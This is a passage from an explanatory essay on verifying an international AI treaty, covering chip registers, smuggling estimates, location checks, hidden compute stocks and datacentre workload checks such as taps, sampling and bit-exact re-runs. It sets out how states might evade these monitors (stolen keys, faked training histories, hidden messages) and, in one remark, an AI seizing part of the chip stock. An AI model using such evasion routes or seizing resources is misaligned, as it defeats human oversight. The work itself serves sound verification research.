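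A datacentre with 1,000 H100e or fewer is hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building. In a year, 79 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and they would draw only about 100 kilowatts. Satellites and electricity records would almost certainly not reveal a cluster that small.

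## Accounting for chips and the size of a hidden project

Monitors can keep count of advanced AI chips even if they cannot recognise the buildings that house them. These chips come from a small number of factories, so inspectors could record each one there and track it for the rest of its working life. A chip missing from its registered place would then be a warning, even if nobody knew where it had gone.

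### Why count chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret datacentres. The world has tens of thousands of datacentres, only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Splitting a training run among many buildings does not reduce the number of chips it needs.

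Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might be enough if an agreement only had to control sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips. They expect that a state could too easily hide smaller sites by putting AI chips among other computers or building in secret. They think governments would have to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials. A lost chip may even be harder to find than lost plutonium, because it gives off no radiation and looks much like any other computer part.

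The parties also have to decide which chips to count. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria in American export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker sells it for datacentres. These criteria exclude phones and most home computers. MIRI's *Summary* of their work describes most of these as too weak to need monitoring for now, but adds that states will have to widen the definition as algorithms improve.

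*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could use that many in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. A register of AI chips therefore covers the hardware that present methods need. It would not help with the method Byrnes expects, which might run on a gaming graphics card.

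### From the factory to the scrapyard

A factory makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Inspectors could compare the number of wafers that enter production with the number of working chips that leave. They would also have to examine the faulty chips, because a factory could report good ones as scrap. If a factory made 10 million chips a year and falsely scrapped 1 per cent of them, it would have 100,000 unrecorded chips.

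The chips then go to other companies, which package them with memory and mount them in servers. From this point a register could link each chip's serial number to an owner and an address. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. Every sale would need a new entry. If both the buyer and the seller had to report the sale, a dishonest dealer would need an accomplice or a fake customer.

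Customs officers could check the serial numbers again at the border, but only if they open the boxes. According to CNAS (2025), an American think tank, most of the Chinese chip sellers interviewed by journalists said they used simple tricks such as relabelling shipments as tea or toys. American officials have responded by hiding location trackers in some shipments. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said officials tracked only selected shipments under investigation. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which credits the story to Reuters, adds that officials were using the trackers to build legal cases. Trackers can expose suspected dealers, but smugglers can throw away any they find.

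Once the chips are in a datacentre, inspectors can visit and check a random sample against the register. If one registered chip in 400 is missing, a sample of 1,200 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. But some chips will be absent for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a clerical error. If 1 per cent are, the sample will contain about 12 innocent gaps and 3 suspicious ones, and chance alone could easily produce 15 innocent gaps.

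Between visits, cameras and guards at the exits could make it harder to remove chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips to a few well-guarded sites, where their owners could still use them remotely. Fewer sites would mean fewer exits to watch. Scher and Thiergart note that nuclear treaties are a precedent for this kind of shared monitoring.

The last step is disposal. If chips last about five years, a steady stock of 200 million would lose 40 million a year. An owner who falsely reported 1 per cent of those as destroyed would gain 400,000 unrecorded chips a year. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the destruction, or at least match the serial numbers of the scrap with the register.

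All this works best for chips that enter the register at the factory. Millions of AI chips already exist, and as far as Scher and Thiergart knew in 2024, nobody had tracked them centrally. To find them, governments would have to rely on owners' declarations, makers' sales records, intelligence and informers.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to control computing hardware. Governments can control where it goes, or makers can change its design. A suitable design could help prove a chip's location.

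Such a chip would hold a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. To check the chip's location, a monitor's server sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is different every time.

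No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the exchange takes time t, the distance d between the server and the chip must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so it would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server there, and nobody could pass it off as a chip in Singapore. An operator can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away, but has no way to make it seem closer. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further.

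Scher and Thiergart see it as an advantage that this method might reveal only a chip's general location, since a state may not want to disclose the exact address. But this imprecision makes the method much better at catching smuggling between distant countries than diversion within one. Moving a chip 50 kilometres to a secret site would change the shortest possible round-trip signal time by only a third of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could hide. A chip that stops responding gives monitors a warning, though it may just be broken or switched off.

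A stolen key would defeat the method. Engineers who extracted a chip's private key could put it in a cheap device at the declared address. The device would answer every message on time, and the server would measure the distance to the device while the real chip could be anywhere. If every chip has its own key, the engineers would have to repeat the extraction for each one. But a flaw deliberately built into the design could expose thousands of keys at once, so each side would want to examine the other's designs and test finished chips.

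The H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by the most capable states. MIRI also warns that chipmakers did not design current chips to resist such attackers. Scher and Thiergart estimated that new chips with better security would take at least two years to develop. A quicker option is to seal an existing chip and a small secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They allowed one to two years to develop the enclosures and another year to make and fit them. Technicians can only fit these enclosures to chips that have already been found.

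### What smuggling shows

American export controls are a real-world test of how well a government can track chips. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips, and it has refused licences for China by default, as C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) notes. Many of these chips have still reached China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet, which is generally legal.

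Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100e that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted or missing. The researchers reduced this total for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it for undiscovered cases. They assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, though the true share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. It gave about 700,000 H100e.

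The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but each depends heavily on a guess about something nobody observed. The researchers based the detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They also could not tell how many of the chips for sale in China came from the diversion cases they had already counted.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing capacity in the diversion allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The other case, which involves a small example of chip accounting, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s because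 most are newer and faster. The count did not show where they had gone, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none went to China.

A single inspection may not be enough either. One broker's $120 million order reportedly triggered a mandatory visit because of its size, with Nvidia staff checking that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

An agreement might track chips better than export controls do, because selling smuggled AI chips is not a crime in China, and a treaty would oblige both governments to stop it. That would help against private smugglers. But if the Chinese government violated the treaty, it could collect chips through existing dealers or order Chinese companies to hand over chips they had already bought.

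China also makes its own AI chips, which Huawei designs and SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, produces. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e by legal import or domestic production by the end of 2025, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for smuggling. Under a treaty with China, inspectors could count SMIC's output as they would any other factory's, so the main risk would be an undeclared factory.

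Such a factory would be hard to equip. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns. Scher and Thiergart think tracking these machines and other critical parts could probably prevent secret chip production for years. They are less confident about what would happen if other production methods became practical, especially if a highly capable AI helped a state develop them. Older lithography machines can also print usable AI chips, though less efficiently, so monitors would have to track those too.

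### How much could be missing

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has estimated how much computing capacity a state could hide under a treaty. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in datacentres that both can audit. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the goal is to delay superintelligence until 2040.

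Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how governments would find existing chips. Most are in giant datacentres that are hard to hide, and governments would trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and factories. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, put about 99 per cent of AI compute in large datacentres that countries could declare.

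The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. Assuming that both the diversion and the American search are competent, the authors estimate that China could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median was about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that monitors detect the project. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller stock of about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has some 200 million. The authors had differing intuitions about these figures and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

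The table compares these amounts with the developers' estimated capacity at the end of 2025. It also shows how long each would take to repeat the computation used to train Grok 4, with chips running at a third of their peak speed.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of 200 million | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Comparable capacity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 5 weeks | Slightly less than xAI |
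| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 12 days | Slightly less than OpenAI |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 6 days | OpenAI and Anthropic together |

Even a small percentage loss could therefore equip a project as large as a leading AI company of 2025. The number of physical chips would be smaller than the table suggests. Judging by the Megaspeed figures, one Nvidia B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so 500,000 H100e would take only 200,000 B200s. It would take even fewer chips of any later model.

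To notice the loss, monitors have to balance the books. For the whole world, the missing amount M is

M = P − D − C

where P is everything the factories have produced, D is what has verifiably been destroyed or worn out, and C is what inspectors have counted, all in H100e. If P is 200 million and the true loss is 500,000, the combined error in the three figures has to be below 0.25 per cent for the loss to show at all. To be confident, monitors would want it well below that. An error of 1 per cent in production alone is 2 million H100e, four times the hidden stock.

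Current estimates are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI's median estimate and its 3 per cent share imply a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. The interval for smuggling alone spans 1.3 million H100e, about 6 per cent of that stock.

Two things could make the task easier. One is to account for each country's chips separately. China had about 9 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's figures. The same share of 200 million would be 18 million, and a gap of 500,000 would be 2.8 per cent of that, which is much easier to detect. But this works only if monitors know how many chips entered the country, which smuggling conceals.

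The other is to start early. If the world had 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 and has 200 million three years later, about nine-tenths of the later stock dates from after 2025. Governments could have recorded those chips at the factory. Each year they wait adds to the number they will have to find later. Production records would be worth keeping even if nobody signed a treaty for several years.

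A discrepancy in the chip accounts also has to be convincing enough to act on. Plan A would let each side destroy the other's datacentres if it detected a violation, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* lists quick and reliable detection as the first challenge for that threat. A discrepancy of 0.25 per cent that might be a bookkeeping error is a poor reason for such an attack, but it could still justify an inspection or closer scrutiny of particular companies.

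### How far a hidden project could get

The AI Futures Project expects some cheating and relies on the cheaters being slow. One of its authors gave the main figures in the discussion below *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz. A covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The author estimated a chance of about 10 per cent that it would build an AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal itself would collapse or badly weaken by then.

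The reasoning is that compute drives progress. In the branch with 500,000 hidden H100e, about half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, 200 times what the covert project has. Without a deal, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030, so a project that started cheating in 2029 might need only another year or so of full-speed work to reach its goal. If progress were simply proportional to compute, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would need about 30 years to do that work. The group's more complicated model gives somewhat more than a decade, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

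The paper says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated much of AI research, because the violator would then have less left to do.

The 30-fold handicap also falls short of the standard Scher and Thiergart set. Because they were considering states that might spend billions of dollars to cheat, they wanted verification to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They accepted that weaker measures could still be useful, particularly in combination.

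### If better algorithms reach the hidden project

Better algorithms let a hidden project do more with the same chips. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, which seems to help a violator. The AI Futures Project replies that publication removes much of the reward for finding better algorithms, because competitors can copy them at once. Regulators would also slow algorithmic progress, so lawful AI would improve mainly through additional chips, which a covert project could not get by copying published research.

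Several participants in the discussion of the plan doubted that this would work. One imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. In this scenario, academics suspect that the model has also become cleverer, but the benchmarks do not show it. By the time an American agency with 200 employees raises the matter, European and American companies have copied the method. This critic did not think regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Another participant reported that a co-author of the plan had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowing has to come from regulation rather than publication.

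The factor of two would make a large difference to the estimates. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress reported earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so at half that pace it would fall threefold every two years. A project that received all the improvements would make up for a 30-fold shortage of compute in a little over six years. If the normal rate is tenfold a year, it would take about three years. The project would then only match what the leading laboratories could do before the deal, but those laboratories were already close to superintelligence. The group's estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on regulators slowing algorithmic progress much more than the critic expects, or on keeping many improvements from the violator.

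Another critic wanted to penalize spreading new methods and limit research to people with a security clearance. He thought researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Under his proposal, Chinese officials would work inside American laboratories and Americans inside Chinese ones. Someone replied that both governments would then learn of any such algorithm, and each could run it on chips hidden from the other. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay.

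A discovery like the one Byrnes expects would make the size of the hidden stock almost irrelevant. At his upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a human-level AI, 500,000 H100e could run five million of them at once. One reader asked whether the group's model allowed for a violator rushing to develop a brain-like design. The reply was that sudden improvements that need far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. That is a fair reason to think success unlikely in any one year, but it is less reassuring over the 10 or more years that the plan has to last. A state with half a million spare chips could also run many more experiments than the people who have tried so far.

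### When everyone else has stopped

Plan A lets the lawful stock of chips keep growing, so a hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total. Some critics would rather destroy much of the existing stock, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them. One estimated that rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years, so nobody could return to the race immediately even if the agreement collapsed. He also trusted governments to control factories and machines far more than he trusted them to control ideas.

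One of the plan's authors replied that this could make a small hidden stock much more dangerous. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little advantage, because others would have lawful AI at least as capable. After a general shutdown, the same chips might be the largest AI project in the world. He imagined a scenario in which, by 2040, the violator had improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 and was a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over restarting lawful development dragged on. He thought the shutdown might still be at least as good as Plan A, but he did not think this was obvious.

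The critic answered that spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of exposing such a project, and that the other side would then bomb it. The critic added that a clever AI would have less to work with in a world without large datacentres or robot factories, whereas under Plan A it might find a way to seize a small part of an enormous legal stock. Someone else objected that states would still be tempted to cheat, since each could gain power by having a better AI than the other.

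The critic also pointed out that chips wear out. He thought most fail after about five years of use, and a violator could not replace them if every factory had closed. If four-fifths failed every five years, 100,000 chips would fall to 20,000 after five years and 4,000 after ten. The violator could slow the decline by keeping some chips switched off as spares, but would have less computing power in the meantime. A lasting project would need a secret factory, which is much harder to hide than a warehouse of servers.

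## Checking what a declared datacentre is used for

A chip can be at its registered location and still be training a forbidden model. Its owner may declare the building, let inspectors count the servers, and say that they are all being used to answer customers' questions. Monitors need to find out whether the declared work took place, whether the rules allow it, and whether the chips did anything else. They could learn all this by reading everything on the machines, but few owners would agree, because the machines hold model weights, research code and private messages.

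Most proposals therefore keep the data inside the building and release only a short result, such as pass or fail. Nuclear researchers have built a system called CIVET that works this way. It analyses radiation from a warhead on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. Datacentres are harder to check this way because they run millions of different jobs a day, and checking those jobs takes computers nearly as complicated as the ones being checked.

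### Security features inside the chips

The most direct approach is to have the AI chips record what they run. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. If the monitors approve that software, it can record which program ran on which data and sign the record with the chip's private key. Baker and colleagues call the signed record a workload certificate. An owner might delete an incriminating certificate, so the chip would also keep a count of certificates issued that can only go up. If the count is 5,000 and the owner produces 4,990 certificates, ten are missing.

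A related feature, Confidential Computing, encrypts data so that only an agreed program on a particular chip can use it. Monitors could use this to test a model for dangerous abilities without seeing its weights or showing the owner the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

However, the party being checked owns the chips and may have designed them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in broadly similar products made by Intel and AMD. Software updates often cannot fix flaws in the silicon, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current AI chips are secure enough. Baker and colleagues share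 that doubt and expect the next generation to be little better.

Opening up the chips would not rule out tampering either. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The layout stayed the same, and the change was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

### Recording what goes in and out

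Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing datacentres. Naci Cankaya of MIRI describes such a scheme in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft in which he asks readers to look for mistakes. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

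The scheme relies on hashes, which are short numbers that a computer calculates from any amount of data. The same data always give the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. An owner can therefore give monitors a file's hash without revealing anything about the file, but cannot later swap the file for another without the monitors noticing.

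The process has six steps.

1. Monitors put a network tap on each cable that connects a group of chips to the outside. A splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, copies the light passing through the cable.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the copied traffic and sends only those to the monitors. The owner recalculates them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The owner stores the traffic and lists which jobs it belongs to.
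4. The monitors later pick some of the hashes at random and ask to have the data behind them checked.
5. The owner feeds those data into a sealed set of computers inside the datacentre. The computers check the data against the hashes, run the same model on the same input, and compare the two outputs.
6. The sealed computers release a pass, or the hashes of whatever failed.

The owner and the monitors don't have to trust each other's computers. The sealed area holds at least three independent systems: one trusted by the owner, one by the monitors and one by a third party. No result leaves the area until the systems agree. The fast chips that re-run the model never receive the recorded output, so a rigged chip cannot simply return the expected answer.

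Deciding where to put the taps means balancing how much they capture against how practical they are. Baker and colleagues note that a tap on the links between individual chips would capture the most information, but those links carry terabytes a second and often use proprietary technology that manufacturers would have to redesign. Links between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second, still enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Cankaya suggests starting further out, at the edge of a group of a few hundred chips, where the traffic is mostly text, files and instructions.

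### Checking a random sample

Re-running all the recorded work would take a second datacentre of similar size. A small random sample is enough to expose widespread cheating. Suppose that 1 per cent of the recorded jobs are false, perhaps because a different model produced the output. Each random check then has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 500 checks all miss is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of catching at least one false job is about 99.3 per cent. In general, if a share p of the jobs is false and monitors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

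1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Jobs checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of jobs barely affects the chance of catching a cheater. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 500 checks reveal as much there as they would at a site with a million requests. Repeating the 500 checks every day for a week would give monitors a 97 per cent chance of catching an operator that cheats on 0.1 per cent of jobs.

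This calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false job and that the owner cannot predict which jobs the monitors will choose, which is why the hashes have to come before the selection. It also treats all jobs as alike. If the owner hid the forbidden work in one enormous job among a million small ones, 500 checks would have only a 0.05 per cent chance of picking it, so monitors should give larger jobs a larger chance of selection.

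Above all, the records have to be complete. If the owner leaves out a forbidden run, every recorded job may still be accurate, and no number of checks on those jobs will reveal the missing run.

### When two honest runs disagree

A check can also fail when nobody has cheated. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). A re-run under different conditions can therefore produce slightly different numbers, and occasionally a different word in the model's output.

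If monitors accept near matches, the owner could cheat by making small unreported changes to the software, or by hiding a message in the choice between outputs that would both pass. Insisting on exact matches may cause false alarms. For example, if one honest job in 1,000 failed its check and monitors ran 500 checks a day, an honest site would have at least one failure on 39 per cent of days.

The monitors could decide to act only when three or more checks fail in a day. An honest site would then set off an alarm on about 1.4 per cent of days, or five times a year, while a site with 1 per cent false jobs would do so on 91 per cent of days. But a site with 0.1 per cent false jobs would set off an alarm on only 8 per cent of days. One critic of Cankaya's draft argued similarly that a cheater can stay within the normal rate of errors until the monitors learn to ignore them, and so does not have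 to evade the sample.

Exact reproduction would remove most of this noise. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya tested whether it is possible by running several families of language model, including Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, with ordinary software on rented Nvidia chips. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when they used the same chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips, even on different physical chips from two cloud companies.

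The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finished. Of the conditions that matter, only the batch size changes while a model is in use, so the owner would have to record just that one extra whole number each time the model runs.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In tests, it reproduced every bit of the chips' intermediate results. Most of the tests covered separate parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small model, but one covered a complete pass through it. Monitors might therefore be able to check work without owning the same chips as the suspect.

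Such imitation is slow, however. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as long as running them, so one second of work would take nearly three hours. Cankaya thinks his program could be made much faster, and a long delay could be acceptable if only a small sample is checked.

The critic doubted that operators could keep results exactly reproducible across a whole fleet, because any software update might change them. Anyone with serious work might then move it to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that the leading inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the inference code for its V4 model fully reproducible. The critic conceded the point for inference but not for training.

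### Why training is harder to re-run

Inference divides into small, separate pieces. An answer depends on the model, the input and the settings, and monitors can usually repeat it in seconds or minutes. Training changes the model at every step, so each step depends on all the earlier ones. But developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. Monitors could start from one checkpoint, repeat the training that followed, and check whether they get the next one.

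Each of these checks takes a lot of computing. If a 60-day run on 100,000 chips saves 1,000 checkpoints, the training between two consecutive checkpoints takes 1.4 hours. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need six days to repeat it, and two months to check ten such stretches. Saving checkpoints more often would make each check shorter but require more storage. Rounding differences also carry over from one step to the next, although Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which these differences stayed small compared with the signs of cheating.

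Even a perfect match may not be enough, because an owner could invent a training history that passes. The owner could join stretches from two different runs, and a random check would probably miss the one false join because the stretches themselves are genuine. The owner could also write a training program that appears to learn but actually copies in weights prepared earlier.

To make this harder, monitors could require random starting weights and a random order for the training data. They could also test whether each checkpoint remembers the data it has just seen, as genuine checkpoints tend to. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random order is also impossible in forms of reinforcement learning where the model generates its training data as it goes.

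Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. This would suit an agreement about which models people may use much better than a ban on creating a model, since the audit would come after the violation. But a complete ban on large training runs would be easier to verify than a rule that allows approved ones. Monitors could check that inference and other permitted work account for everything the chips did, without reconstructing any training history.

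### Looking for work that is missing from the records

One way to check what a datacentre is used for is to account for its chip time. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. Suppose sample re-runs indicate that the declared jobs need 2.2 million chip-hours, and power sensors show that another 0.1 million were idle. The remaining 0.1 million could be about 4,200 chips running undeclared work all day.

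Power use gives only a rough estimate of how much computation a datacentre has done. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may do anything from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of the useful work it is capable of, depending on the job and how well engineers have programmed it. An owner could exploit this by declaring the same job twice or adding instructions that do nothing. Monitors could search for duplicates and check whether each declared job's speed and power use match what they would expect, but some error would remain.

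How much error is tolerable depends on the rule. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 79 H100s could reach the limit within a year, and they would make up 0.08 per cent of a site with 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect violations that use thousands of chips for months. They expect external sensors to be most useful early in an agreement, before better algorithms make a small undeclared share of a site's computing dangerous.

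Monitors could also block hidden jobs by filling a machine's memory with random data, then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it within a deadline. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes at least 1,000. A machine that responds in time must therefore be holding the random data, which leaves no space for a secret model.

A test that fills the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, so it would be run only occasionally. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has begun experiments with it. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

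Because large training runs need very fast connections between groups of chips, MIRI also suggests limiting the speed of those connections. Suppose a group of chips running a model produces a million tokens, or fragments of words, every second. Sending those tokens at four bytes each requires a link of only 32 megabits a second. Sending one full update of a model with a trillion two-byte parameters over the same link would take almost six days.

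Real datacentres also move files, software and instructions. If the permitted speed were a hundred times higher to allow for this, an update would take 83 minutes. That is fast enough for the distributed training described earlier, in which sites exchange an update every 500 ten-second steps. So either the limit has to be tight, or monitors have to check what the traffic contains.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on measures of this kind, is optimistic that they would buy time. One measure is to recompute a datacentre's outputs precisely enough that its owner could use less than 0.01 per cent of the available capacity for hidden messages. This would stop a developer from smuggling out the text that models produce during secret reinforcement learning. The essay guesses that the measures might take around a year to put in place, and that developers would need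 at least another year to get around them, unless AI was speeding up their research.

Power use and network traffic also give some indication of the kind of work a site does. MIRI proposes that monitors study sample jobs at a datacentre to learn which patterns are harmless. In a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, an AI agent used readings such as power, temperature and memory use to tell training from inference. Baker and colleagues consider this evidence too coarse to verify detailed rules, so they class it as a supplement to stronger methods.

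### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the stronger methods into six layers. Each could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. The first three are technical, and the other three depend on people.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record and sign what each chip runs | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough; chips may need replacing |
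| Network taps | Compare traffic with declared work | Could be added to existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Power and other sensors | Account for chip time, alongside sample re-runs | Could be added to existing chips; needs trusted clusters and further research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Help staff to report violations | Ready to implement, but of uncertain effectiveness |
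| Interviews with staff | Find inconsistencies or admissions | Simple and already used elsewhere, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the owner's help | Already in use, but of uncertain effectiveness and hard for others to check |

The layers are less independent than they appear in the table. This is partly an advantage, because a state that wanted to install faulty taps or sabotage a chip design would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. But a shared weakness could also defeat several layers at once. For instance, taps and sensors both need trustworthy computers to analyse their data.

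Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Another problem is that precise results might require a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

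### A datacentre that both sides trust

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on datacentre computation, but could after roughly five years of serious effort. This estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

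Harack and colleagues propose that states first build verification hardware with a single narrow purpose and install it in datacentres to supply evidence of what the chips had done. States would also set up a datacentre whose hardware and software both sides had verified. It could analyse confidential evidence and report whether the work complied, without showing either side the other's secrets. Because verification can itself expose military or commercial secrets, Harack and colleagues also consider neutral ground as a location.

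This approach is attractive because the two sides would have to examine one facility and some simple devices thoroughly, instead of trusting millions of complex AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest how rivals might share control of such a facility. The monitors would supply and guard the computers so that they could rely on the results. The data's owner would control the surrounding room, its cables and its exits so that only the agreed answer could leave.

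Cankaya is more sceptical about hardware that both sides trust. He points out that nuclear researchers have tried to build it for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His own scheme therefore lets each side keep its own computers and compares their answers. The two schemes differ more in cost and timing than in the basic idea, since both send confidential data into a closed facility and let out a verdict. A shared datacentre leaves fewer places to guard, but a sealed area at every site avoids moving the data off site.

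Cryptography might eventually remove the need for either. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its data. The system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is very slow, but monitors need to check only a sample of the work. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day for his fleet of 200,000 chips. If all the proofs passed, monitors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the recorded work was false. These proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' exact rounding, and they cannot reveal a job that the owner never recorded.

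### What a determined state could still try

Cankaya's experiments support one important part of this system, the exact re-running of inference. The full scheme is still a design, and a state that wanted to defeat it could build a replica and practise in secret until it found a reliable attack. Cankaya replies that the state would have to succeed every time to stay hidden, because the monitors need to catch it only once. This argument is persuasive if the monitors can tell an attack from a fault, but critics think this is the least developed part of the draft.

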